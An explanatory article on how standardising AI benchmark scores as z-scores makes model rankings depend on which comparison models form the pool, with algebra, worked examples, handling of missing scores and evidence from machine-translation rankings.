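# Standardising AI benchmark scores: how the choice of comparison models changes which model ranks first

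## Why benchmark scores are standardised before they are averaged

Standardising scores means putting measurements made in different units on a common scale. Evaluators do this to combine an AI model's results on many tests into a single figure. A common method takes the model's score on a test, subtracts the average score of a group of models, and divides by a measure of how widely that group's scores spread. Someone has to choose the group, and with a different group, two models can change places in the ranking even though their answers are the same.

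### Benchmarks and indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models. The score is often the percentage of tasks a model gets right. GDP.pdf, for example, consists of questions about long professional documents. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has each model attempt each of 100 tasks five times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The model's score is the percentage of those 500 attempts that satisfy every item on a checklist.

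Other benchmarks report Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. Judges compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better piece, and a formula turns the wins and losses into ratings. Only the gaps between ratings matter, and adding 300 to every rating would leave them unchanged, so the evaluator has to fix one point on the scale. Artificial Analysis does this on one of its scales by giving a particular version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a rating of 1000. Still other benchmarks measure money. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, the score is the model's final balance in US dollars, averaged over five runs. The score has no upper limit.

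An index combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. Without one, it is hard to choose a model or judge how fast models are improving, because a dozen benchmarks may rank the same models differently. Artificial Analysis builds its index from nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge) and describes the result as "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence".

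Scores on a single benchmark can be compared without rescaling, because 70 per cent is simply better than 60 per cent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used raw scores to compare a candidate model with a baseline on a single benchmark, and rescaled them only when combining results across benchmarks.

### What a plain average does

A benchmark on which models differ by 30 points has far more influence on a plain average than one on which they differ by 2, which the evaluator may not have intended. Suppose a group of models scores between 40 and 70 per cent on one benchmark and between 88 and 90 per cent on another. Model A scores 66 and 88, and model B scores 63 and 90. On the first benchmark, A leads B by 3 points, a tenth of the group's range. On the second, B has the highest score in the group and A the lowest, but they are only 2 points apart. A therefore has the higher plain average,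 77 against 76.5.

This need not be a mistake. If both scores are percentages of tasks solved, their average is the share a model would get right on an exam that drew half its questions from each benchmark. Someone who cares about that exam should use the plain average. But using it is still a decision about how much each benchmark counts, and it is easy to make that decision without noticing. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who build country rankings out of many statistics, notes that equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'".

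When benchmarks use different units, averaging their raw scores can let one benchmark decide the ranking. A June 2026 table on LLM Stats, a site that collects model scores, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at an Elo rating of 1890 on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of office work, and GPT-5.5 at 1769. On GDP.pdf, GPT-5.5 leads by 24.9 per cent to 22.5. If the two scores are averaged for each model, Opus 4.8 leads by 956 to 897. It would still lead if GPT-5.5 had passed every attempt on GDP.pdf and Opus 4.8 had failed every one, because the gap of 121 Elo points is larger than the whole percentage scale.

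An arbitrary choice of currency unit can change which model ranks first. If one benchmark score is the bank balance from running a vending machine, restating it in cents multiplies every difference between models by 100 and can reorder their averages, even though the amounts of money are the same. The OECD's general rule, under the heading "Avoid adding up apples and oranges", is that indicators in different units need a common scale before they are added.

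Scores also need to run in the same direction before they are averaged, because on some tests, such as those that measure a model's errors, a lower number is better. evaluma's tutorial *Ranking Models Across a Benchmark*, which accompanies a software library for comparing models, gives an invented example with three models and three datasets. Two datasets have scores between 0 and 1, and the third records errors of 12, 45 and 28. A raw average puts the model with the error of 45 first, at 15.5, and the model with the error of 12 last, at 4.5. When the tutorial flips the error scale and rescales it to between 0 and 1, the order of the three models reverses.

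They rescaled the errors using fixed bounds, with 0 as perfect and 100 as the worst on the scale. Artificial Analysis similarly subtracts 500 from an Elo rating and divides by 2000 before adding it to its index, so a rating of 1000 becomes 0.25. Percentages have natural bounds, but someone has to choose the bounds for an Elo rating or a bank balance. Z-scores don't need chosen bounds because their scale is calculated from the scores themselves.

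### The z-score

Scores are standardised against a pool, the group of models whose scores set the scale (statisticians call it the reference population). If a pool has three models that score 50, 60 and 70 on a benchmark, the mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by their number, is 60.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how far the pool's scores typically are from their mean. Here the scores differ from the mean by −10, 0 and 10. Squaring these differences keeps the negative and positive ones from cancelling, and gives 100, 0 and 100. The average of the squares is 66.67, and the SD is its square root, 8.16.

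A z-score is a score minus the pool mean, divided by the pool's SD:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the model's score, $\mu$ the pool mean and $\sigma$ the SD. For the three models this gives −10/8.16, 0/8.16 and 10/8.16, that is −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The model need not belong to the pool. A newcomer that scores 80 on the same benchmark gets 20/8.16, or 2.45, if the evaluator leaves the pool as it was.

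The units have now gone. Points divided by points leave a bare number, and so do dollars divided by dollars, so it no longer matters whether someone counted in dollars or cents. The index is then the average of a model's z-scores over the $K$ benchmarks:

$$I = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_K}{K}$$

with the sign reversed on any benchmark where lower is better. Here is the calculation for all four models that have scores on both benchmarks in the June 2026 table, with those four as the pool.

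| Model | GDPval-AA (Elo) | GDP.pdf (%) | Plain average | z, GDPval-AA | z, GDP.pdf | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1932 | 29.8 | 980.9 | 0.84 | 1.34 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 24.9 | 897.0 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 22.5 | 956.3 | 0.67 | −0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1314 | 16.7 | 665.4 | −1.68 | −1.44 | −1.56 |

After standardisation, GPT-5.5 ranks slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 leads by 121 Elo points, which is 0.49 of an SD because the SD of the Elo ratings is 245. GPT-5.5 leads by 2.4 points on GDP.pdf, which is 0.51 of an SD because the SD there is 4.7. The gap between their averages is less than 0.01, too small to mean much, but GDP.pdf now affects their ranking, which it did not before.

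Some rankings calculate the SD by dividing the sum of squares by the number of models minus one, instead of the number of models. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a current ranking of forecasting models that uses average z-scores, does this. For the pool of 50, 60 and 70, it gives an SD of 10 and z-scores of −1, 0 and 1. If every benchmark has the same number of models, this method shrinks all z-scores by the same factor and cannot change any model's place. It could change the ranking if some models lack scores on some benchmarks, because the factor would differ between benchmarks.

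Standardising is a linear change, so it only shifts and stretches the scale. It keeps the shape of the distribution and does nothing about extreme values, as the European Commission's slides on building indices, *Step 4. Normalisation* (2023), point out. *Step 4*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives real figures for countries. School test scores had a mean of 486.94 and an SD of 23.44, while a measure of recent training had a mean of 10.85 and an SD of 7.61. After standardising, both have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. Yet the best country on the school tests gets a z-score of 1.59 and the best on training gets 2.46, because the training leader was further above the mean relative to the spread of scores. Similarly, a model that is far ahead on one benchmark can gain more from it than another model gains from ranking first on a different one. Whether that is a fault depends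 on whether the index is meant to reward outstanding results.

### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores

A z-score measures how far a model's score is from its group's average, in units of the group's spread, so it does not show how well the model performs on the benchmark. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 per cent also give z-scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 98, 98.5 and 99 per cent. A model with a z-score of 1.22 may therefore fail nearly every task or pass nearly all of them. If all three models in the original pool improved by 10 points, to 60, 70 and 80 per cent, their z-scores would stay the same.

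Specialists in educational testing have argued over this distinction since the 1960s. James Popham, a testing specialist, recounts its history in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the educators' association ASCD. During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees and compared each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees, who served as the norm group. This norm-referenced interpretation suited the military, which had limited places and wanted to fill them with the highest scorers. After the war, Glaser worked on teaching materials that brought almost every student close to a perfect score. Teachers could not find out what these students had learned by ranking their near-perfect scores. In 1963 he proposed that teachers instead compare each score with a clearly described skill or body of knowledge, which he called criterion-referenced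 measurement.

Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A student spells 90 per cent of the test words correctly. The criterion-referenced reading is that the student has mastered about 90 per cent of the list. The norm-referenced reading might put the student at the 78th percentile, meaning ahead of 78 per cent of the norm group. The same score could also put the student at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well that group spelled.

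Popham insists that "criterion-referenced" and "norm-referenced" describe interpretations, not tests. AI benchmarks support this, because the same result can be read both ways. "This model passed 70 per cent of the tasks" is a criterion-referenced reading, and "This model is 1.22 SDs above the mean" is a norm-referenced one. The criterion-referenced reading is only as good as the match between the tasks and the skill they represent. A list of 250 words is easy to describe, but the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 have to represent all work at a computer's command line. An Elo rating is norm-referenced because it comes entirely from contests with other models.

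A norm-referenced score therefore depends heavily on the norm group. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines the norm-referenced reading as a comparison with performance "in a specified reference population", which the test's makers might define by age or school grade. It uses a separate term, user norms, for figures from a group that represents no well-defined population, such as everyone who took the test in a certain period. Most pools of AI models seem to be of the second kind. There is no census of models from which to draw a fair sample, so evaluators usually use whichever models they have the time, money and access to test. People have long disputed the choice of norm group in human testing. A measurement text on Lumen Learning, a site for course materials, notes the controversy over intelligence tests whose makers set the norms on mostly white,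 middle-class people and which others then used far more widely.

Most of the SD of 245 Elo points across the four models in the table comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rating is far below the others. An evaluator might reasonably have left it out. With only the other three models in the pool, Opus 4.8 is again ahead of GPT-5.5, this time by 0.48, even though the underlying scores are the same. The choice of pool therefore affects the order of the models as well as the size of their standardised scores.

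## How the pool of models sets the weight of each benchmark

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 changed places when Gemini 3.1 Pro left the pool, although Gemini has the lowest score of the four on both benchmarks. Removing Gemini changed the SDs. A benchmark's SD is the number of points that make up one unit of the index, so it determines how much a one-point lead on that benchmark counts. A little algebra shows that the pool affects the order of two models only through the SDs, and it also shows when a change of pool will reverse that order.

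### Why the pool means cancel

Suppose models A and B both have scores on all $K$ benchmarks. On benchmark $k$ they score $a_k$ and $b_k$, and the pool has mean $\mu_k$ and SD $\sigma_k$. The difference between their z-scores is

$$\frac{a_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}-\frac{b_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}=\frac{a_k-b_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The mean disappears because the calculation subtracts it from both scores. Averaging over the benchmarks gives the gap between the two models in the index:

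$$I_A-I_B=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k-b_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The pool affects the comparison between two models only through its standard deviations. If the pool's mean rises and its standard deviations stay the same, every model's index falls by the same amount and the order is unchanged. This requires both models to have a score on every benchmark, because otherwise the pool's means don't cancel when one index is subtracted from the other.

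Each point by which one model leads another on benchmark $k$ adds $1/(K\sigma_k)$ to the gap between their standardised indices, where $K$ is the number of benchmarks and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the pool's scores on benchmark $k$. Since $K$ is the same for every benchmark, the index ranks models in the same order as a weighted sum of their raw scores in which benchmark $k$ has an implicit weight of $1/\sigma_k$. If the evaluator also assigns explicit weights $w_k$, the weight on a raw point becomes $w_k/\sigma_k$.

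Statisticians who study country and university rankings know this result well. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a university dean who rates staff by an equally weighted average of publications, teaching and administrative work. The three measures are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance (the square of the SD) of 7, while the other two have a variance of 1 each. Publications therefore account for seven-ninths of the variation in the ratings. The dean can correct this by weighting each measure in proportion to 1/SD, which is the same as standardising the measures first.

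Paruolo and colleagues also explain that the ratio of two weights is a rate of exchange, which gives how much a model must gain on one benchmark to make up for losing a point on another. Under standardisation, one point on benchmark 1 is worth $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ points on benchmark 2. The pool determines this rate, so changing the pool will usually change it.

Equal SDs do not give every benchmark the same influence on the final ranking. In a second version of the dean's problem, all three measures have an SD of 1, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the overall rating is then 0.66 for each of those two and only 0.23 for publications. People who do well at teaching tend to do well at administration, so the two measures tend to raise or lower the average together. The squared correlations describe how closely the ranking as a whole follows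 each measure. When any two people are compared, a one-point lead still counts equally on all three measures.

### When two models change places

With two benchmarks, the condition for a reversal is short. Suppose A leads B by $d_1$ points on the first benchmark and trails by $d_2$ on the second. A ranks higher exactly when $d_1/\sigma_1$ is greater than $d_2/\sigma_2$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}>\frac{d_2}{d_1}$$

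The right-hand side is the critical ratio, and it depends only on the scores of A and B. A change of pool reverses the order of the two models when it moves the ratio of the SDs from one side of the critical ratio to the other. Multiplying both SDs by the same factor doesn't change the order, so it makes no difference whether the SDs are calculated with $n-1$ or $n$.

This explains the near tie between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus leads by 121 Elo points on GDPval-AA and trails by 2.4 points on GDP.pdf, so GPT-5.5 ranks higher only if a GDP.pdf point is worth more than 50.4 Elo points (121/2.4). It is worth 52.1 Elo points with all four models in the pool, which puts GPT-5.5 slightly ahead, but only 22.7 without Gemini, which puts Opus ahead. The value changes because Gemini's low scores raise the SD from 69 to 245 on GDPval-AA but only from 3.0 to 4.7 on GDP.pdf.

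When an index has more than two benchmarks, A ranks higher if its leads add up to more than its deficits, after dividing each lead and deficit by that benchmark's SD. No single critical ratio determines the ranking in this case.

### A worked example with six models

This example uses invented scores to make the arithmetic easier to follow. The first pool has four models, A to D. The second pool adds E and F, which score lower than any of the first four on both benchmarks.

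| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Index, pool of A–D | Index, pool of A–F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| B | 84 | 50 | 0.00 | 1.02 |
| C | 88 | 20 | −0.45 | 0.22 |
| D | 86 | 30 | −0.45 | 0.47 |
| E | 40 | 5 | – | −1.42 |
| F | 50 | 5 | – | −1.17 |

In the pool of four, the mean on benchmark 1 is 87 and the scores differ from it by 3, −3, 1 and −1. The squares sum to 20, so the variance is 5 and the SD is 2.24. On benchmark 2, the mean is 35, the differences are 5, 15, −15 and −5, the variance is 125 and the SD is 11.18. A's z-scores are 3/2.24 = 1.34 and 5/11.18 = 0.45, which average 0.89. B's are −1.34 and 1.34, which average zero.

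With E and F in the pool, the means fall to 73 and 25 and the SDs rise to 20.09 and 16.83. A's z-scores become 17/20.09 and 15/16.83, or 0.85 and 0.89, for an index of 0.87. B's become 11/20.09 and 25/16.83, or 0.55 and 1.49, for an index of 1.02, so B now ranks first.

A leads B by 6 points on benchmark 1 and trails by 10 on benchmark 2, so A ranks above B only if the SD of benchmark 2 is more than 10/6, or 1.67, times that of benchmark 1. This ratio is 5.0 in the first pool and 0.84 in the second. Benchmark 1's share of the total weight therefore falls from 83 per cent to 46 per cent, below the 62.5 per cent at which A and B tie. The first four models all scored between 84 and 90 on benchmark 1, so adding two models that scored 40 and 50 multiplied its SD by nine. Scores on benchmark 2 already ranged from 20 to 50, so adding two scores of 5 raised its SD by only half.

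C leads D by 2 points on benchmark 1 and trails by 10 on benchmark 2, so their critical ratio is also 5.0, which is why they tied in the first pool. In the larger pool, D is clearly ahead.

The OECD handbook notes that extreme values have a greater effect on a standardised index, but this is true only for the model that has them. An extreme score shrinks the standardised gap between two other models, so that benchmark has less effect on how they compare. Adding E and F, whose most extreme scores were on benchmark 1, cut A's lead over B on that benchmark from 2.68 SDs to 0.30 SDs.

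Decision analysts call this change rank reversal and have studied it for decades. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces the systematic work to Belton and Gear, who examined the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method that ranks options using pairwise judgements. They showed that adding an option worse than another on every criterion, or nearly identical to an existing one, could reorder the original options. As a remedy, they proposed scaling each criterion by the best option instead of by the whole set. In a numerical study of supplier selection in *PEJWAK*, Edalatpanah (2026) also found that rankings could reverse when the set of suppliers changed, and attributed the reversals to the step that rescales the scores.

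The closest parallel to a z-score index comes from machine ethics, with moral theories in place of benchmarks and actions in place of models. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simulated agents to act under uncertainty about which moral theory is right. In their "variance voting", the agent scores the available actions under each theory, divides those scores by the theory's SD, multiplies them by its confidence in the theory, and picks the action with the highest total.

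Ecoffet and Lehman tested the method on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. Utilitarianism, which counts total harm, favours diverting it. Deontology, which judges actions by rules, opposes causing the one person's death. When they added a "doomsday" action that both theories rate far below the other two, the agent switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing in many cases, although it never chose doomsday. The new action had increased utilitarianism's standard deviation much more than deontology's.

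Their scores show how large the effect can be. With five people on the track and only the two original actions, the SDs are 2 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, and the theory in which the agent has more confidence wins. Doomsday raises the SDs to 140 and 4.5. The agent now does nothing unless its confidence in utilitarianism is above about 89 per cent. (This treats the choice as a single situation. The agents in the experiments averaged the variance over many situations, so their thresholds differed.)

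One repair is to remove hopeless options before calculating the SDs. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this would work in the doomsday case, but that it isn't clear how to extend it to more complex ones. The six-model example shows one difficulty. A rule that removes every model that another beats on both benchmarks would remove E and F, but also C and D, because A beats each of them on both. That leaves only A and B, which tie in a pool of two.

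The reversal that puts B first seems hard to justify for someone choosing between A and B, because testing E and F does not change how much it is worth to solve a task. The new ranking can be defended on the grounds that E and F show models can score far below 84 on benchmark 1, which makes a gap of 6 points look small. A second defence is that z-scores treat the benchmarks equally. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper, compares ways of putting moral theories on a common scale and tentatively concludes that equalising their variances is the best way to give each theory an "equal say". Z-scores give benchmarks an equal say in the same sense, but over the whole pool, and someone choosing between A and B has no reason to want that equality to cover E and F.

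### What one added model does to the spread

The effect of a single newcomer has an exact formula. Suppose a pool of $n$ models has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ on some benchmark, and a model with score $x$ joins. The mean moves towards the newcomer by $(x-\mu)/(n+1)$. The squared distances of the old scores from the new mean add up to

$$n\sigma^2+\frac{n(x-\mu)^2}{(n+1)^2}$$

and the newcomer's own squared distance is

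$$\frac{n^2(x-\mu)^2}{(n+1)^2}$$

Adding the two and dividing by $n+1$ gives the new variance:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}}=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\sigma^2+\frac{n}{(n+1)^2}\,(x-\mu)^2$$

MathWorld's *Sample Variance Computation* derives the equivalent rule for a variance that divides by $n-1$.

The first term shrinks the old variance slightly, because there is one more model to divide by. The second grows with the square of the newcomer's distance from the mean. The spread increases when the second outweighs the loss in the first, which happens when

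$$|x-\mu|>\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

Adding a model to a pool of four widens the spread of scores only if the new model is more than 1.12 SDs from the pool's mean. For a pool of 50, the threshold is 1.01 SDs. A model closer than this narrows the spread, which gives the benchmark more weight per point. Because the formula squares the distance, a model far above the mean widens the spread as much as one equally far below it.

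In the pool of A to D, a new model raises the SD if it scores more than 2.5 points from the mean on benchmark 1, or more than 12.5 points from the mean on benchmark 2. Model E scores 47 points below the mean on benchmark 1, so adding it raises the variance from 5 to 4 + 353.44 = 357.44, for an SD of 18.9. On benchmark 2, E scores 30 points below the mean, which raises the variance from 125 to 100 + 144 = 244, for an SD of 15.6. The ratio of the benchmark 2 SD to the benchmark 1 SD is then 0.83, so adding E is enough to rank B ahead of A, even without F.

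A much stronger newcomer could also put B first. If it scored 72 on benchmark 1 and the mean of 35 on benchmark 2, the variances would be 40 and 100. The ratio of the standard deviations would then be 1.58, just under the critical 1.67, and B would lead by 0.75 to 0.72.

A new model changes the SD less in a larger pool. A model 3 SDs from the mean raises the SD by 50 per cent when it joins a pool of four, but by about 7 per cent when it joins a pool of 51. ScoringBench, the ranking of forecasting models that uses average z-scores, had 51 models when Landsgesell and colleagues compared its ranking methods, and they report that five more have joined since they wrote their paper. The ranking calculates the SD on each dataset across all the models, so each new model can change the weights a little for every model. Even when the order of the models stays the same, these changes make old and new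 editions of an index harder to compare, a drawback of standardising that Paruolo and colleagues also mention.

### Which pairs a change of pool can reverse

If A scores at least as high as B on every benchmark and higher on at least one, A dominates B and ranks higher in any pool. This is because every term $(a_k-b_k)/\sigma_k$ in the gap is zero or positive, and at least one is positive, whatever the SDs are. The only requirement is that the SDs are above zero wherever the two models differ, which is always true if both are in the pool. In the worked example, A dominates C and D and stays ahead of them in both pools, though its lead over D falls from 1.34 to 0.40.

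Ecoffet and Lehman use this argument to prove that variance voting never picks an action if every theory rates another action at least as highly and at least one rates it higher. They accept that an irrelevant option will sometimes change the choice, which Arrow's theorem on voting shows is unavoidable for a method of this kind.

If neither model dominates the other, A leads on at least one benchmark and B on at least one other, so some conceivable pool would put A first and another would put B first.

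To put A ahead, pick a benchmark on which it leads and add models in pairs. Both members of each pair score exactly the pool mean on that benchmark. On every other benchmark, one of them scores $s$ points above the mean and the other $s$ points below. The means stay where they were. After $m$ pairs have joined a pool of $n$ models, the variance on the chosen benchmark is

$$\frac{n}{n+2m}\,\sigma^2$$

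which approaches zero as $m$ grows. On the other benchmarks it is

$$\frac{n\sigma^2+2ms^2}{n+2m}$$

which approaches $s^2$. A's lead on the chosen benchmark, divided by an ever smaller SD, grows without limit, while the terms from the other benchmarks settle at fixed values. With enough pairs, A's lead outweighs everything else. Choosing a benchmark on which B leads puts B ahead in the same way.

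Adding just two models may be enough to change which model ranks first. If two models that scored 77 and 97 on benchmark 1, and 35 each on benchmark 2, joined the pool of A to D, the SDs would be 6.06 on benchmark 1 and 9.13 on benchmark 2. The second SD would be 1.51 times the first, and B would lead A by 0.57 to 0.52.

The construction also works with a different $s$ for each benchmark, and each SD then approaches its chosen value. So an evaluator who could put any models in the pool could produce any set of positive weights. Real evaluators can only use models that exist, and a model that does well on one benchmark often does well on others. The proof therefore shows that the order of such a pair is never guaranteed, but not how often real pools reverse it.

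### A pool of two

The smallest possible pool is A and B alone. Their mean on each benchmark is halfway between their scores, so each is the same distance from it, and that distance is also the SD:

$$\sigma_k=\frac{|a_k-b_k|}{2}$$

When A and B are the only models in the pool, the better model on each benchmark gets a z-score of 1 and the other gets −1, whether the gap is half a point or 50 points. A's index is its number of wins minus its number of losses, divided by the number of benchmarks. The index therefore depends only on how many benchmarks each model wins, and A and B tie because each wins one.

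If the two models have equal scores on a benchmark, the SD is zero and the z-score is undefined. To avoid dividing by zero, Landsgesell and colleagues add a billionth to every SD, and Ecoffet and Lehman add a millionth to the variance. Both models then get a z-score of zero, so the benchmark has no effect on their order, which is reasonable when it doesn't separate them.

Standardising each pair of models separately prevents a third model from affecting the result, but it can produce cycles. Suppose X scores 70, 60 and 50 on three benchmarks, Y scores 60, 50 and 70, and Z scores 50, 70 and 60. X beats Y on two of the three, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so there is no best model. In a single pool, all three have an index of zero and tie. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that any method of this family produces such cycles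 if it sets the scale afresh for each set of options, and gives this as a reason to set the scale once, across all the choices a person might face. A single pool of models also rules out cycles, because it gives each model one number, but a third model can then affect the order of the other two.

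## Which changes of pool move the ranking

Pools change when an evaluator adds last year's models for comparison, drops small models to save money, or lists one model several times at different settings. A benchmark gains weight in the index when its SD falls relative to those of the other benchmarks, so an evaluator can usually predict which benchmarks a change will favour by checking on which benchmarks the models that join or leave differ most from the rest.

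### Weak models and leading models

Adding old or small models to the pool usually shifts weight from easy benchmarks to hard ones. Suppose six leading models score 70, 74, 78, 82, 86 and 90 on an easy benchmark and 10, 18, 26, 34, 42 and 50 on a hard one. The SDs are 6.8 and 13.7, so a point on the easy benchmark counts twice as much as a point on the hard one. If six old models join the pool, all scoring 20 on the easy benchmark and 0 on the hard one, the SDs rise to 30.4 and 17.8, and a point on the easy benchmark counts only 0.59 times as much as a point on the hard one. The easy benchmark's SD rises more because the old models are 60 points below the leaders' average on it. They are only 30 points below on the hard benchmark, because the leaders average just 30 there and scores can't go below zero.

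Some tests, however, reward economy, so a model that barely attempts the task can score very well. Adding weak models to the pool may leave the SD about the same on these tests.

Restricting the pool to leading models moves weight back to the easier benchmarks. The weights also depend on how the evaluator picks the leaders. Selecting models with high scores on one benchmark in the index removes every low score on that benchmark but leaves some low scores on the others. Suppose scores on two benchmarks follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, and the evaluator keeps the top half on benchmark 1. The SD of benchmark 1 shrinks to $\sqrt{1-2/\pi}$, or 0.60, of its original value, while the SD of benchmark 2 shrinks only to 0.92. Relative to benchmark 2, a point on benchmark 1 now counts 1.5 times as much as before. Choosing the leading models by their coding scores therefore tends to give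 coding more weight in the index.

### Saturated benchmarks

A saturated benchmark's effect on the index depends on which models are in the pool. In a pool of leading models, the effect is very large. If six of them score 95, 96, 97, 97, 98 and 99, the SD is 1.29, and a one-point lead is worth 0.77 of an SD. Another model would need a lead of more than 10 points on the hard benchmark above, where the SD is 13.7, to offset that.

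Much of that lead may be luck. If the saturated benchmark has 100 tasks and each model tries each task once, one point is one task. A model that would solve 97 per cent of such tasks in the long run will typically score about 1.7 points above or below 97, which is more than the SD of the whole pool's scores. Standardising gives these chance differences as much weight as the real differences on the other benchmarks.

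If the pool also contains many old models that fail the benchmark, the same saturated benchmark is light. In the simplest case, a share $p$ of the pool scores 100 and the rest score 0, and the SD is

$$\sigma = 100\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If each model scores either 0 or 100 on a benchmark, the standard deviation is 14 points when one model in fifty can do the tasks, 50 when half can, and 14 again when all but one can. In a pool that covers many generations of models, each point on a benchmark therefore adds least to a model's standardised score when about half the pool has solved it. That is also when the evaluator can learn most from the benchmark about which half a model belongs to.

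### Outliers and near-copies

An extreme score shrinks the standardised gaps between the other models, and the risk is greatest for scores with no upper limit, such as the bank balance from a simulated business. Suppose nine models finish with balances spaced evenly from $4,000 to $6,000. The SD is $645, and the best model is 3.1 SDs ahead of the worst. If a tenth model finishes with $50,000, the SD rises to $13,514, and the gap between the best and worst of the original nine shrinks to 0.15 SDs.

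The outlier gains less than its balance suggests. In a pool of $n$ models, no member can have a z-score above $\sqrt{n-1}$, because its own score raises the SD. With ten models the limit is 3, and the $50,000 model is already so close to it that a balance of a million dollars would barely raise its z-score. If an evaluator leaves the model out of the pool and scores it against the remaining models, its z-score is 70.

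Near-copies of one model act differently. Suppose $m$ copies with score $x$ join $n$ other models, whose scores have mean $\mu$ and SD $\sigma$. The new variance is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}\,\sigma^2+\frac{nm}{(n+m)^2}\,(x-\mu)^2$$

As copies join the pool, the first term falls on every benchmark. The second depends on how far the copied model's score is from the average. Benchmarks on which the model scores near the average therefore gain weight relative to those on which it scores far from it. For example, suppose ten models have an SD of 10 on each of two benchmarks, and the pool gains ten copies of a model that scores at the mean on benchmark 1 and 20 points below the mean on benchmark 2. The SDs become 7.1 and 12.2, so a point on benchmark 1 counts 1.7 times as much as a point on benchmark 2. With very many copies, the ratio of the SDs approaches the ratio of the other models' typical distances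 from the copied model, rather than from their own mean.

At least fifteen of the 51 entries in ScoringBench's pool are versions of a single model, realTabPFNv2.5, that Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned with different scoring rules. A pool that lists one language model at several effort settings also counts that model more than once. Merging the settings into one entry avoids this.

### Missing scores

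The pool's means cancel only when both models have a score on every benchmark. Tables of AI scores are often incomplete, and a simple way to handle the gaps is to average whatever z-scores a model has, but then the means affect the order too.

Suppose there are two tests, each with an SD of 10. Model X has taken only test 1, where its z-score is 1, so its index is 1. Model Y also has a z-score of 1 on test 1, and it scored 50 on test 2. If the pool's mean on test 2 is 45, Y gets a z-score of 0.5 there, averages 0.75 and trails X. If the mean is 35, Y gets 1.5, averages 1.25 and leads. The SDs are the same in both cases. In general, with a test 2 mean of $\mu_2$,

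$$I_Y-I_X=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{50-\mu_2}{10}\right)-1$$

which is zero when the mean is 40. Each point by which the mean falls adds 0.05 to Y's index and nothing to X's, so adding a few weak models to the pool could be enough to put Y ahead.

A model can rank below another that has never outscored it on any test. For example, if Y had beaten X on test 1 with a z-score of 1.2, Y would still trail X, 0.85 to 1, at a mean of 45.

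The problem is worse when each test has its own pool. Evaluators may run a hard new benchmark only on leading models. A leading model with a z-score of 1.5 on an old benchmark that was run on every model may get a z-score of 0 on the new one, because it is average for that strong group. Including the harder test lowers its index from 1.5 to 0.75. A developer that chooses which scores to publish could raise its model's index by leaving out benchmarks where the comparison models are strong.

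Every remedy for missing scores has a drawback. Comparing X and Y only on tests that both have taken again stops the pool means from affecting their order, but in this example it discards test 2 and leaves a tie. Filling in X's missing score with the pool average, a z-score of 0, gives X an index of 0.5. Y then leads whenever the test 2 mean is below 50, so the ranking still depends on that mean. Landsgesell and colleagues automatically drop a dataset if too many models fail on it. This keeps the table nearly complete, but the choice of models can then affect which datasets count. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a value on its Capabilities Index, which uses a statistical model instead of averaging z-scores.

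### Evidence from machine translation

The clearest test of these effects on real data concerns translation systems, which the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks each year by human judgement. For several years, annotators scored each translated sentence from 0 to 100, and WMT converted the scores to z-scores using each annotator's own mean and SD, to correct for strict and lenient annotators. But an annotator's average can be low either because the annotator is strict or because the translations were bad, and z-scores don't distinguish the two.

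Knowles (2021) gives a small example in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*. In a batch of four translated sentences scored 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 has a z-score of 0. The same score has a z-score of 0.39 in a batch of 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch of 25, 50, 75 and 100. (WMT calculates the SD with $n-1$.) A translation therefore gets a higher z-score when it shares a batch with worse ones.

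Until 2018, WMT designed its batches so that almost all of them contained sentences from every system. In 2019, for some language pairs, it began showing annotators whole documents, each translated by one system. Batches held about 100 sentences and there were often ten or more systems, so many batches could not include every system. Each batch is like a benchmark, so the new design created missing scores.

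Knowles recalculated WMT's rankings for 2018 to 2020 after removing one system and checked whether the remaining systems stayed in the same order.

| Change to the data | Order changed, every system in nearly every batch | Order changed, whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked system removed | 4 of 21 rankings | 18 of 25 rankings |
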